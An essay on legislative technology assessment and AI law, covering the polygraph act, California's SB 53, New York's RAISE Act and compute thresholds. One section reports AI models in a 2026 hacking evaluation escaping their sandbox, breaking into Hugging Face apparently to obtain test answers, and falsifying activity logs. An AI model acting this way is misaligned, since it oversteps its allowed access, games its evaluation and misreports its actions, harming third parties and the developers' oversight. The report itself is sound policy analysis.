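Under the Act's 180-day rule, investigators needed a warrant for an e-mail up to 180 days old, but could get an older one with a subpoena or a court order that was easier to obtain. The Senate committee understood that e-mail companies often kept copies for about three months to safeguard their systems. The rule may have seemed reasonable when old messages were leftover backup copies. Once people started to keep years of correspondence with their e-mail provider, it gave the least protection to most of their mail. The drafters knew how the technology worked in 1986, but they put a number that depended on it into the statute with no way for an agency to revise it.

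The rest of the Act held up better. Doyle (2011) told Congress in *Privacy* that, 25 years later, it was still a federal crime to capture other people's communications with a device without court approval or the consent of one of the parties.

### The polygraph study and the 1988 employment law

OTA's 1983 study of lie detectors had a clearer effect on the text of a law, although nobody commissioned it for that law. A polygraph records changes in a person's breathing, circulation and skin during questioning, and an examiner then judges whether the person is lying. In 1983 the Reagan administration was planning to test many more federal employees. The chairman and senior minority member of the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether the tests worked.

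The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) appeared nine months after the request. OTA kept it short by leaving out privacy, ethics and whether the tests were useful for other reasons, such as frightening people into confessing. The advisory panel included the president of a firm of polygraph examiners and David Lykken, a psychologist and one of the technique's best-known critics. A psychologist from Boston University led the team, which reviewed the published experiments and the studies of real investigations.

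The team concluded that nobody could give a single figure for the accuracy of polygraphs, because the result depended on the examiner, the questions, the person tested and the purpose. They found meaningful but limited evidence of validity only for investigations of specific incidents, such as a particular theft. For screening, where the examiner asks people in general terms whether they are honest or loyal, they found four relevant studies. All had serious flaws, and none tested the uses the administration proposed.

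The House Committee on Government Operations included a section on the study in its own report about federal polygraph use. Other members of Congress then applied the findings to private employers, who were giving around two million tests a year by the late 1980s. The House passed a bill to ban these tests except in two industries, and a group of senators introduced an alternative in December 1987. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the report on the senators' bill, explains that it distinguished between types of test instead of types of industry. It banned screening applicants and randomly checking staff, because there was no evidence that those tests were valid, and allowed tests about a specific loss under strict conditions. OTA had drawn the same line, and the senators quoted its conclusion on screening in support.

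The senators also used other sources, and took their safeguards for the remaining tests largely from Defense Department regulations. F. Lee Bailey, a celebrity lawyer who supported polygraphs, told the committee that the 15-minute tests common in workplaces hardly counted as polygraph tests. The committee explained that even a fairly accurate test can be unfair. It calculated that if a polygraph were right 95% of the time, 47 innocent people in every 1,000 tested would still fail. The number makes sense if about 50 of the 1,000 are guilty. Then about 47 of the 950 innocent people would fail, as would about 47 of the 50 guilty ones, so only about half of those who failed would be guilty. The senators therefore prohibited employers from punishing anyone based on a test result alone.

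The law mostly kept the senators' distinction. According to Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, the Act eliminated 85% of existing tests, which matches the Senate committee's estimate of the share used for screening. However, the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests* reports that the final text also let firms test applicants for jobs as security guards or with access to controlled drugs. Those are screening tests, so OTA's findings did not support the exceptions. Presumably, Congress thought the risks in these jobs justified the exceptions, or the industries lobbied effectively.

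The debate also showed how easily a finding can lose its qualifications. Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the bill, said a recent OTA study indicated that 25% of examiners' conclusions were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*. But OTA had said in 1983 that the research couldn't support any single figure.

The resulting Act does well on the five tests for an enforceable provision. An employer knows whether it is a private employer, and an inspector can find out whether it gave a job applicant a lie detector test. The Act let the Labor Department investigate and impose fines of up to $10,000, a ceiling that has since risen with inflation. The law is still in force. The senators deliberately defined "lie detector" broadly enough to cover future devices.

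Part of the reason is the kind of question OTA answered. Drafters can turn a finding about whether a device works for a particular purpose into a prohibition. The surveillance study described a large, shifting problem and a range of possible solutions, which left drafters with much more to decide.

### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to reduce the number of House committees and cut their staff by a third. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies to give his party the moral authority to cut the executive branch. OTA took up less than 1% of the legislative budget, and it mainly served committees that were also facing cuts. Congress ended OTA's funding in November 1995.

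Critics also complained that a study that took 18 months could miss the bill it was meant to inform. Congress already paid for CRS and the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), and could ask the National Academies for advice, so some members thought OTA duplicated the work of these bodies. Democratic Senator Harry Reid called OTA "a luxury" that Congress could no longer afford. Some Republicans thought the office leaned left, an impression dating from its troubled early years, and resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's planned missile shield.

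OTA's defenders included senior Republicans such as Senator Chuck Grassley, who sat on its board and argued that it had saved far more than it cost. He credited it with saving $368 million on a Social Security Administration computer purchase and with helping to save $60 billion on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal programme to make substitutes for oil. The $60 billion would have funded OTA for more than 2,700 years, but the claim is generous, since falling oil prices had also undermined the case for synthetic fuel. Grassley's more modest example was better supported by events, as OTA had studied whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, would save money by paying for pneumonia vaccines and cervical smear tests, and Congress had passed both proposals.

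The claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was weak. CRS mostly summarises existing research, GAO mainly audits government programmes, and neither had the staff to do the polygraph review in the same way. The complaint that OTA was slow was fairer, though the polygraph study shows that it could work faster on a narrow question. As for bias, even the conservative Heritage Foundation's witness, who argued for abolition, said that OTA did "good work and useful work". He wanted to abolish it for the symbolism. Graves and Schuman, who campaign for a new office and are not neutral, think symbolism was by far the most important reason for abolition, and the testimony supports them.

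*The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, offers a broader explanation of OTA's behavior. Advisers to a president do well by sharing the president's politics, since they have one boss. OTA had hundreds of bosses in two parties and two chambers, any of whom might one day control its budget. It learned to be neutral to survive, which is why it balanced its panels and offered options rather than telling members what to do. In this account, OTA's neutrality came more from its position than from the virtue of its staff, so an office with different bosses might not be neutral.

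OTA's strategy of writing reports that helped both sides a little kept it alive for two decades but won it few passionate supporters, because neither side gained enough to fight for it. An attempt to move its work to the Congressional Research Service nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress, whose budget might have shrunk as a result, opposed the move.

### GAO's technology team

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so in principle it could reopen OTA by funding it, and several members have tried. Congress has instead funded a substitute inside GAO. It began with a $500,000 trial, which in November 2002 produced a report on the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. Outside reviewers thought GAO had done very well but warned that its audit culture was "quite different" from what technology assessment needed. Auditors check what a programme did against what it should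 have done, while technology assessors have to estimate what might happen and admit how uncertain the estimate is.

GAO published a few such reports a year until January 2019, when it set up the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) with 49 staff. The team has since grown to more than 100, according to Transformer, which makes it similar in size to OTA. But in 2020 less than half of STAA's resources went to technology assessment. The rest went to auditing federal science programmes, advising on good practice in engineering projects, and developing new tools for GAO's own auditors.

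STAA also lacks OTA's board of legislators, who chose the office's studies and so had reason to read them. It answers instead to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO for a 15-year term. This protects STAA from the sort of symbolic cut that closed OTA, because Congress would have to confront its main auditor. It also means that no group of members is especially responsible for STAA's work. A 2004 bill would have given a GAO assessment centre a board like OTA's, but later drafts reduced the board to an advisory role and the proposal was never enacted.

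STAA has published assessments of generative AI that, like OTA's reports, set out policy options. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that Congress should hire its own experts, and called the team "better than nothing" but no replacement for OTA.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

The strongest attempt to revive OTA came in 2019. A bipartisan House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended bringing it back, and the House voted $6 million to restart it. Members of both chambers also introduced a bill to address criticisms of the old model, with shorter, faster studies and easier access for ordinary members. The Senate preferred to build up STAA and wait for a study by the National Academy of Public Administration. That study recommended more work by STAA and CRS and a small new office under a science and technology adviser to Congress, and OTA remained closed.

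The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, revives the idea of a science adviser for Congress. It would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. House and Senate committees would recommend six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA, and the leaders of the two chambers would pick one for a five-year term. The adviser and deputy would have to come from different agencies. Any member of Congress could ask the office for an assessment. The office would also hold monthly briefings, help committees recruit technical staff, and keep a database of congressional fellows.

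A new OTA could serve today's Congress by lending its experts to committees, which CRS no longer does, and helping committees hire their own. Committees need staff to read and use the office's studies, but they have far fewer than in the early 1990s, while the staff of the House leadership more than doubled between 1994 and 2016. Graves and Schuman warn that for this reason a new OTA might be less effective than the old one, even with the same people.

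The draft is much weaker as a way to produce technology assessments. It includes no bipartisan governing board, advisory panels, outside review or duty to publish, and it sets no budget. OTA couldn't keep up with requests even though it limited who could make them, and this office would take requests from all 541 members. It could also accept unpaid staff, and its monthly briefings would feature "leaders in technology industries", which would again make Congress dependent on the people it wants to regulate.

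The commission published the text as a draft, which a member of Congress would have to introduce as a bill. Kosar thought in June 2026 that Congress can fund such offices at any level it likes but doesn't seem to want to. Zach Graves told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year, compared with OTA's old budget of about $45 million in today's money. Members also know that many voters think Congress already has too many staff.

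### The European parliamentary offices

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and a parliamentary committee chooses its subjects, normally seeking agreement among the parties. The office published a study of ChatGPT and similar models in the spring of 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. If OTA had started one of its usual 18-month assessments on the day ChatGPT appeared, it would have finished at the end of May 2024, after the European Parliament and the Council had adopted the AI Act.

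Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, mostly writes briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review. They are much cheaper than OTA's reports and easier to read before a debate. A short briefing can explain what a technology is and where experts disagree, but it has little room for original research, such as a survey of what government agencies are doing.

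STOA, a panel of members of the European Parliament, commissions studies from outside researchers. Like OTA's reports, these studies usually end in policy options. Unusually for a legislature, the Parliament can't formally propose laws, so the studies have to influence legislation through amendments.

### Influence on AI law

It is hard to find an AI provision that came from any of these offices, partly because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law for STAA to influence, the Bundestag can put pressure on the German government but doesn't vote on EU laws such as the AI Act, and Britain had passed no general AI statute by the end of 2025.

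STOA had the best opportunity to influence AI legislation, and it has the most plausible case for having done so. In April 2021 the Commission proposed requiring people who use AI to make deepfakes, meaning realistic fake pictures or recordings, to disclose it. *Tackling Deepfakes in European Policy*, which outside researchers wrote and STOA published that July, pointed out that the proposal placed no such duty on the companies that make the tools. One option it offered was to require these companies to build labelling into their tools. Article 50 of the final AI Act does require providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form.

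The resemblance is close, but it doesn't prove influence. Parliament and the Council added the providers' duty after generative AI had become a major public concern, when many others were suggesting the same thing. A committee report like the one on the polygraph bill, which quotes a study and explains what the drafters took from it, would be much better evidence. Legislatures could make it easier to judge these offices by asking committees to record which finding led to a clause.

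OTA may have had more effect on AI than any of its successors, through the 1988 polygraph law. The Act covers any device similar to a polygraph that an employer uses to judge whether somebody is honest. Some companies sell software that analyses a job applicant's face, voice or answers in a recorded interview, and a program that scores applicants for honesty could well meet that definition. An employer using one would then be subject to inspections and fines that Congress established decades before the product existed.

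## Expert groups convened for a single law

A government without a technology assessment office can ask a group of experts for a single report. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did this on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which borrows heavily from the experts' report.

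### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The bills cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. SB 1047 prescribed safety measures. SB 53 lets large developers choose their own measures but requires them to publish and follow those measures.

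| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training a model | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Unsafe models | No use or release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a published summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off the models they control | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | No audit, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
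| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Computing centres | Check who their largest customers are | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | The same, but mainly for staff who work on the most serious risks |
| State body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services |

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required each developer to hire an auditor every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to keep their test results for as long as the model was available plus five years, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, so the auditor would have had records to examine. The governor and the legislature would have appointed a nine-member board, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. The board would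 have written regulations for the audits.

The attorney general would have enforced SB 1047, but with less power than its critics sometimes implied. The blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer faced fines only if its failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise the attorney general could only ask a court to order a change in conduct. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it allows a fine of up to $1 million for a violation that hurts nobody.

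In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to choosing whom to regulate by the cost and size of their models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

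These objections don't explain SB 53 very well. It uses the same training-compute threshold as SB 1047 to decide which models it covers, and it reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also doesn't consider how people use the models. The main change was that it required much less of companies, so industry opposition probably mattered more than the veto message suggests. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, and eight California members of Congress had written to Newsom calling the risks hypothetical, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

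### How the working group was chosen

Newsom asked three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They drew the other members from their own institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has 23 authors, of whom 14 came from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie.

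The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and non-profit groups each provided at least a quarter of them. Another 24 experts reviewed the draft. The final version appeared on 17 June, less than nine months after the veto, about as long as OTA spent on its polygraph study.

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, but little existed about the worst risks because the disasters had not happened. Bommasani and colleagues replied that evidence includes more than observed harm. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without watching one explode. The group drew on simulations and the history of other industries. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, had known far more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. The group therefore recommended rules that make companies produce evidence,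 which later legislators can use to write better rules.

It called this approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should use their expertise, but someone independent should be able to check what they claim. The report recommended:

- public disclosure of safety practices, security, testing before release, sources of training data and how people use the models;
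- evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for researchers, because companies' terms of service often let them ban people who look for flaws;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- a system for reporting incidents, compulsory for developers and open to users.

The report took no position on any bill.

### What the legislature kept

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he rewrote it to include the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

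The group's influence is much easier to trace than OTA's on the 1986 privacy act. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) name the working group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for transparency, but the legislature deleted "third-party evaluations" when it copied the sentence. The group had called outside assessment essential, but the law doesn't require it or protect researchers who might volunteer to do it.

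The section on published frameworks follows the report most closely. A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it determines when a model's abilities become dangerous, protects the model from theft, and manages risks from using the model inside the company. The report had recommended disclosure in most of these areas.

The legislature accepted the group's basic design for incident reporting, in which developers must report, members of the public may report, and the state can pass reports on to other agencies. It also followed the group's advice to start with a narrow definition of an incident so that minor reports would not overwhelm officials. But the group had attached conditions to that advice, recommending frequent reviews of the criteria and suggesting that agencies be given the power to widen them. SB 53 includes a yearly review by the Department of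 Technology, but it covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Neither the department nor the Office of Emergency Services can change what counts as an incident.

Commenters on the March draft complained that it didn't precisely define terms such as "incident" and "harm." The group responded mainly by putting more emphasis on the benefits of a narrow definition, and left the legislature to write one.

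The whistleblower section solves one problem that the report identified. Most whistleblower laws would not protect an employee who reports that a company broke its own safety policy without breaking any law. Because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, breaching one is now illegal, and an employee can report it. But the section covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, while the report had noted that most existing protections apply to all employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments. An engineer with no safety role can still use an older state law that protects people who report illegal conduct.

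### Two provisions and the five tests

The duty to publish and follow a framework has a clear scope, since a developer knows its own revenue and how much computation it used. Anyone can check whether a framework exists and covers the ten subjects, but the bill sets no particular standards for the content, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. For example, a developer has to explain its approach to using outside evaluators, but could presumably answer that it rarely uses them. A vague framework is also harder to breach than a precise one, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove specific promises.

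Enforcement is the weakest part of SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue, and nobody routinely inspects developers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that the state will have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer can easily revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to publish has been in force since 1 January 2026.

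The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold. But the section on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law without facing a fine under it.

What a developer must report is much less satisfactory. There are four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or injury;
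- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Under the Act, a developer has no duty to report the theft of even the most dangerous model until someone is hurt. The Act defines "critical safety incident" twice, and the definition in the whistleblower section also covers theft that causes property damage. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the Act gives it no power to demand one. Only a new statute can add to the list of reportable incidents. The reporting provision is in force, and a serious incident tested it within seven months.

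### The law's first year

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems while it measured how good they were at hacking. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that the evaluator METR later found that some 700 AI agents had joined the attack and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs.

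California learned about the attack as everyone else did, because the companies chose to disclose it. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so three of the four categories plainly did not apply.

The fourth category is less clear. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. Models that falsify logs are arguably deceiving their developer to defeat its monitoring. The state would still have to show that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer alone makes the first judgement about that.

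Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user requested, even if no one was injured, as long as this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its yearly audits might also have found weaknesses in the sandbox, though an auditor could easily have missed a flaw OpenAI didn't know about.

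Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. Even if the incident was not reportable, he could ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework and whether its public statements about its safety practices were misleading, because SB 53 covers both. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged a separate breach, saying OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Although this is an allegation rather than a finding, it shows what SB 53 added, since a developer that ignored its own safety policy before 2026 ran far less legal risk.

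The public doesn't know how many incident reports the state has received. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services only has to publish anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room to experiment and lets the state base later rules on demonstrated risks. That argument depends on the state finding out which risks materialise, and in this case it found out only because the companies told the public. Several members of the original working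 group helped write the November report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which supports the law's approach but concludes that California will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. One sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, has a master's degree in computer science. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) compared the two while New York's bill awaited the governor's signature and found that California had given up safety and liability provisions to get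 its law.

New York then made similar concessions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced most of its text with California's. They removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The California working group thus shaped a second state's law without New York commissioning a report.

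New York improved on California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The amended Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. The office can write regulations and charge developers for its costs, so it does better than California's arrangement on the tests for an enforcer and for revision. But it will have to find people who understand frontier models, and New York adopted California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

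### Utah's Office of AI Policy

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office picks a subject, consults companies, academics and other interested people, and recommends legislation. It can also sign agreements that relax certain rules for a company while it tests a product under supervision. These agreements let officials learn from a real product before the legislature writes a general rule, and they give the company some legal certainty.

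The office started with mental health. It talked to therapists and developers and made an agreement with a start-up that wanted to offer a chatbot to teenagers. The legislature used the office's work in a 2025 law, HB 452, which covers chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy. Companies can't sell users' health information or use what people tell the chatbot to target advertisements at them. They must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI before first use, after a break of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

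An inspector can test most of these requirements by opening an account and keeping track of dates. The fine of up to $2,500 per violation is small, but the state's consumer protection division can collect it without proving that anyone came to harm. The law gives companies a legal defence if they write and file a detailed safety policy, an approach similar to SB 53's but applied to a more specific product. The law's main weakness is its scope, because people can disagree about whether a "reasonable person" would expect therapy from a general-purpose chatbot.

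Utah's approach worked well here partly because the question was small. A rule against catastrophes would be much harder to test in a supervised trial. A company in a trial also helps to define the problem, and the people it might harm may not be included.

### The EU's High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, after an open call for applications. In April 2019 the group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. More than 350 organisations then tried out a checklist based on them.

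The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission based the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems on them, according to its 2021 proposal. The Act's rules on data quality, transparency, human oversight and robustness correspond closely to four of the guidelines' seven requirements. Accountability became more concrete duties, such as keeping technical documents and automatic logs. Social and environmental wellbeing has no equivalent among the binding rules for high-risk systems, probably because nobody could say how a company would prove it. Fairness appears mostly as a duty to check data for bias.

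The expert group's guidelines supplied topics for the Act but not rules that an inspector could apply. For example, the guidelines list human oversight as a principle, which the Act turns into a duty to design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The Act leaves the engineering details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies were still writing years after the expert group had finished.

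### Membership, company ties and what happens afterwards

Critics of expert groups often say the members are too alike. The California authors all came from three elite institutions, and their report left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) suggest a simple way to check for such gaps by comparing the groups of people a document discusses with the people on the body's roster. For a law about rare catastrophes, though, I would worry more about missing practitioners than missing constituencies.

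None of the listed authors or reviewers worked for the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general, who now have to administer the law. Someone from either office might have asked early on exactly what a company would have to report.

Company ties are a more serious concern. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and runs an AI start-up. Cuéllar has since gone to work at Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 regulates, and an adviser on the 2026 report has moved to OpenAI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU group, counted only four ethicists among its 52 members and complained that industry had too much influence. He had helped draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but the group softened the term before publication.

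A later job doesn't prove bias in an earlier report, and the California group also had reviewers from the other side, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. The legislature, not the group, dropped the parts of its advice that would have cost companies the most, such as outside evaluation. Some of Metzinger's concerns also returned in the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI outright, including some forms of social scoring. Governments could still reduce the suspicion of bias with little effort by publishing members' financial interests and requiring them to wait before joining a company that the resulting law covers.

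Temporary groups also take their knowledge with them when they disband. The California group had finished its work a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody was responsible for revisiting the definition of an incident. Some of the expertise survived because several members went on to study how to implement the law, and Michael Chen, one of their co-authors on the 2026 report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But this depended on individual careers and on Carnegie's willingness to publish a second report.

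The July 2026 roadmap from North Carolina's AI Leadership Council gives every recommendation an owner and a date, according to Gaikwad and colleagues, but the protections that would let people challenge the state's own AI decisions remain advisory. California's report named no owners, yet much of it became law within four months because the governor, who could veto the bill, had commissioned it himself.

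## Writing a technical threshold into law: training compute

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both set thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. SB 53 applies to a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high, for the general-purpose models subject to its strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing large-scale risks. Neither the California working group nor the EU's expert group chose these numbers.

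### The arithmetic

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, while the laws set thresholds on the total used in training.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In training, the model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total:

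training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama was a little more than twice the size of GPT-3 but was trained on 52 times as much text. Its training compute was nearly four times the EU's threshold and less than 40% of California's.

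The formula works for models that use every parameter on every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters per token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. An official who put the advertised 671 billion into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model had used six times the threshold.

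### Who chose the numbers

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report larger training runs to the federal government. The order set the figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined something better. No publicly known model had reached it at the time. The first known to do so was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the research institute Epoch AI.

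President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Senator Wiener had already used its threshold in SB 1047, alongside a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 dropped the cost test and kept the threshold. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, shows that SB 53 also kept the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". New York and Illinois then copied California's scope, so a threshold written as a federal stopgap now determines whom three state laws cover.

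The EU's negotiators added their compute threshold late in 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models a political issue. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models, and training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then the best-known model, took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

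The two thresholds have different legal effects. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* tests whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that they do. A provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 defines covered models by the number alone, so a model just below 10^26 is outside the law however dangerous it is, and the developer of a model just above it can't rebut the classification.

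The EU also has a lower compute threshold for deciding what counts as a general-purpose model. The Act defines the term in words, which would leave a small company unsure whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission started from a remark in the Act's preamble about models with a billion parameters, and worked out that eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

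The draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23, after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which academics and non-profits had built for research, were unrepresentative. GPT-3 would count as a general-purpose model under the final threshold. The threshold is only indicative, however, and the Commission makes exceptions, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech would not count.

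### What counts towards the total

Under the guidelines, a company checking a model against the 10^25 threshold should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the company's later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
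| Training any models whose weights the company merges into the new one | Training a larger model from which the new one learns (distillation) |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |
| | Training the separate models that score the new one's answers |

If a company generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The exclusion of distillation probably matters more. A company could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then use its answers to train a small one. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate those answers, but not the 10^26 FLOP spent on the large model.

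SB 53 is much less detailed. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The text doesn't mention synthetic data or merged models, and no agency has the power to fill the gap.

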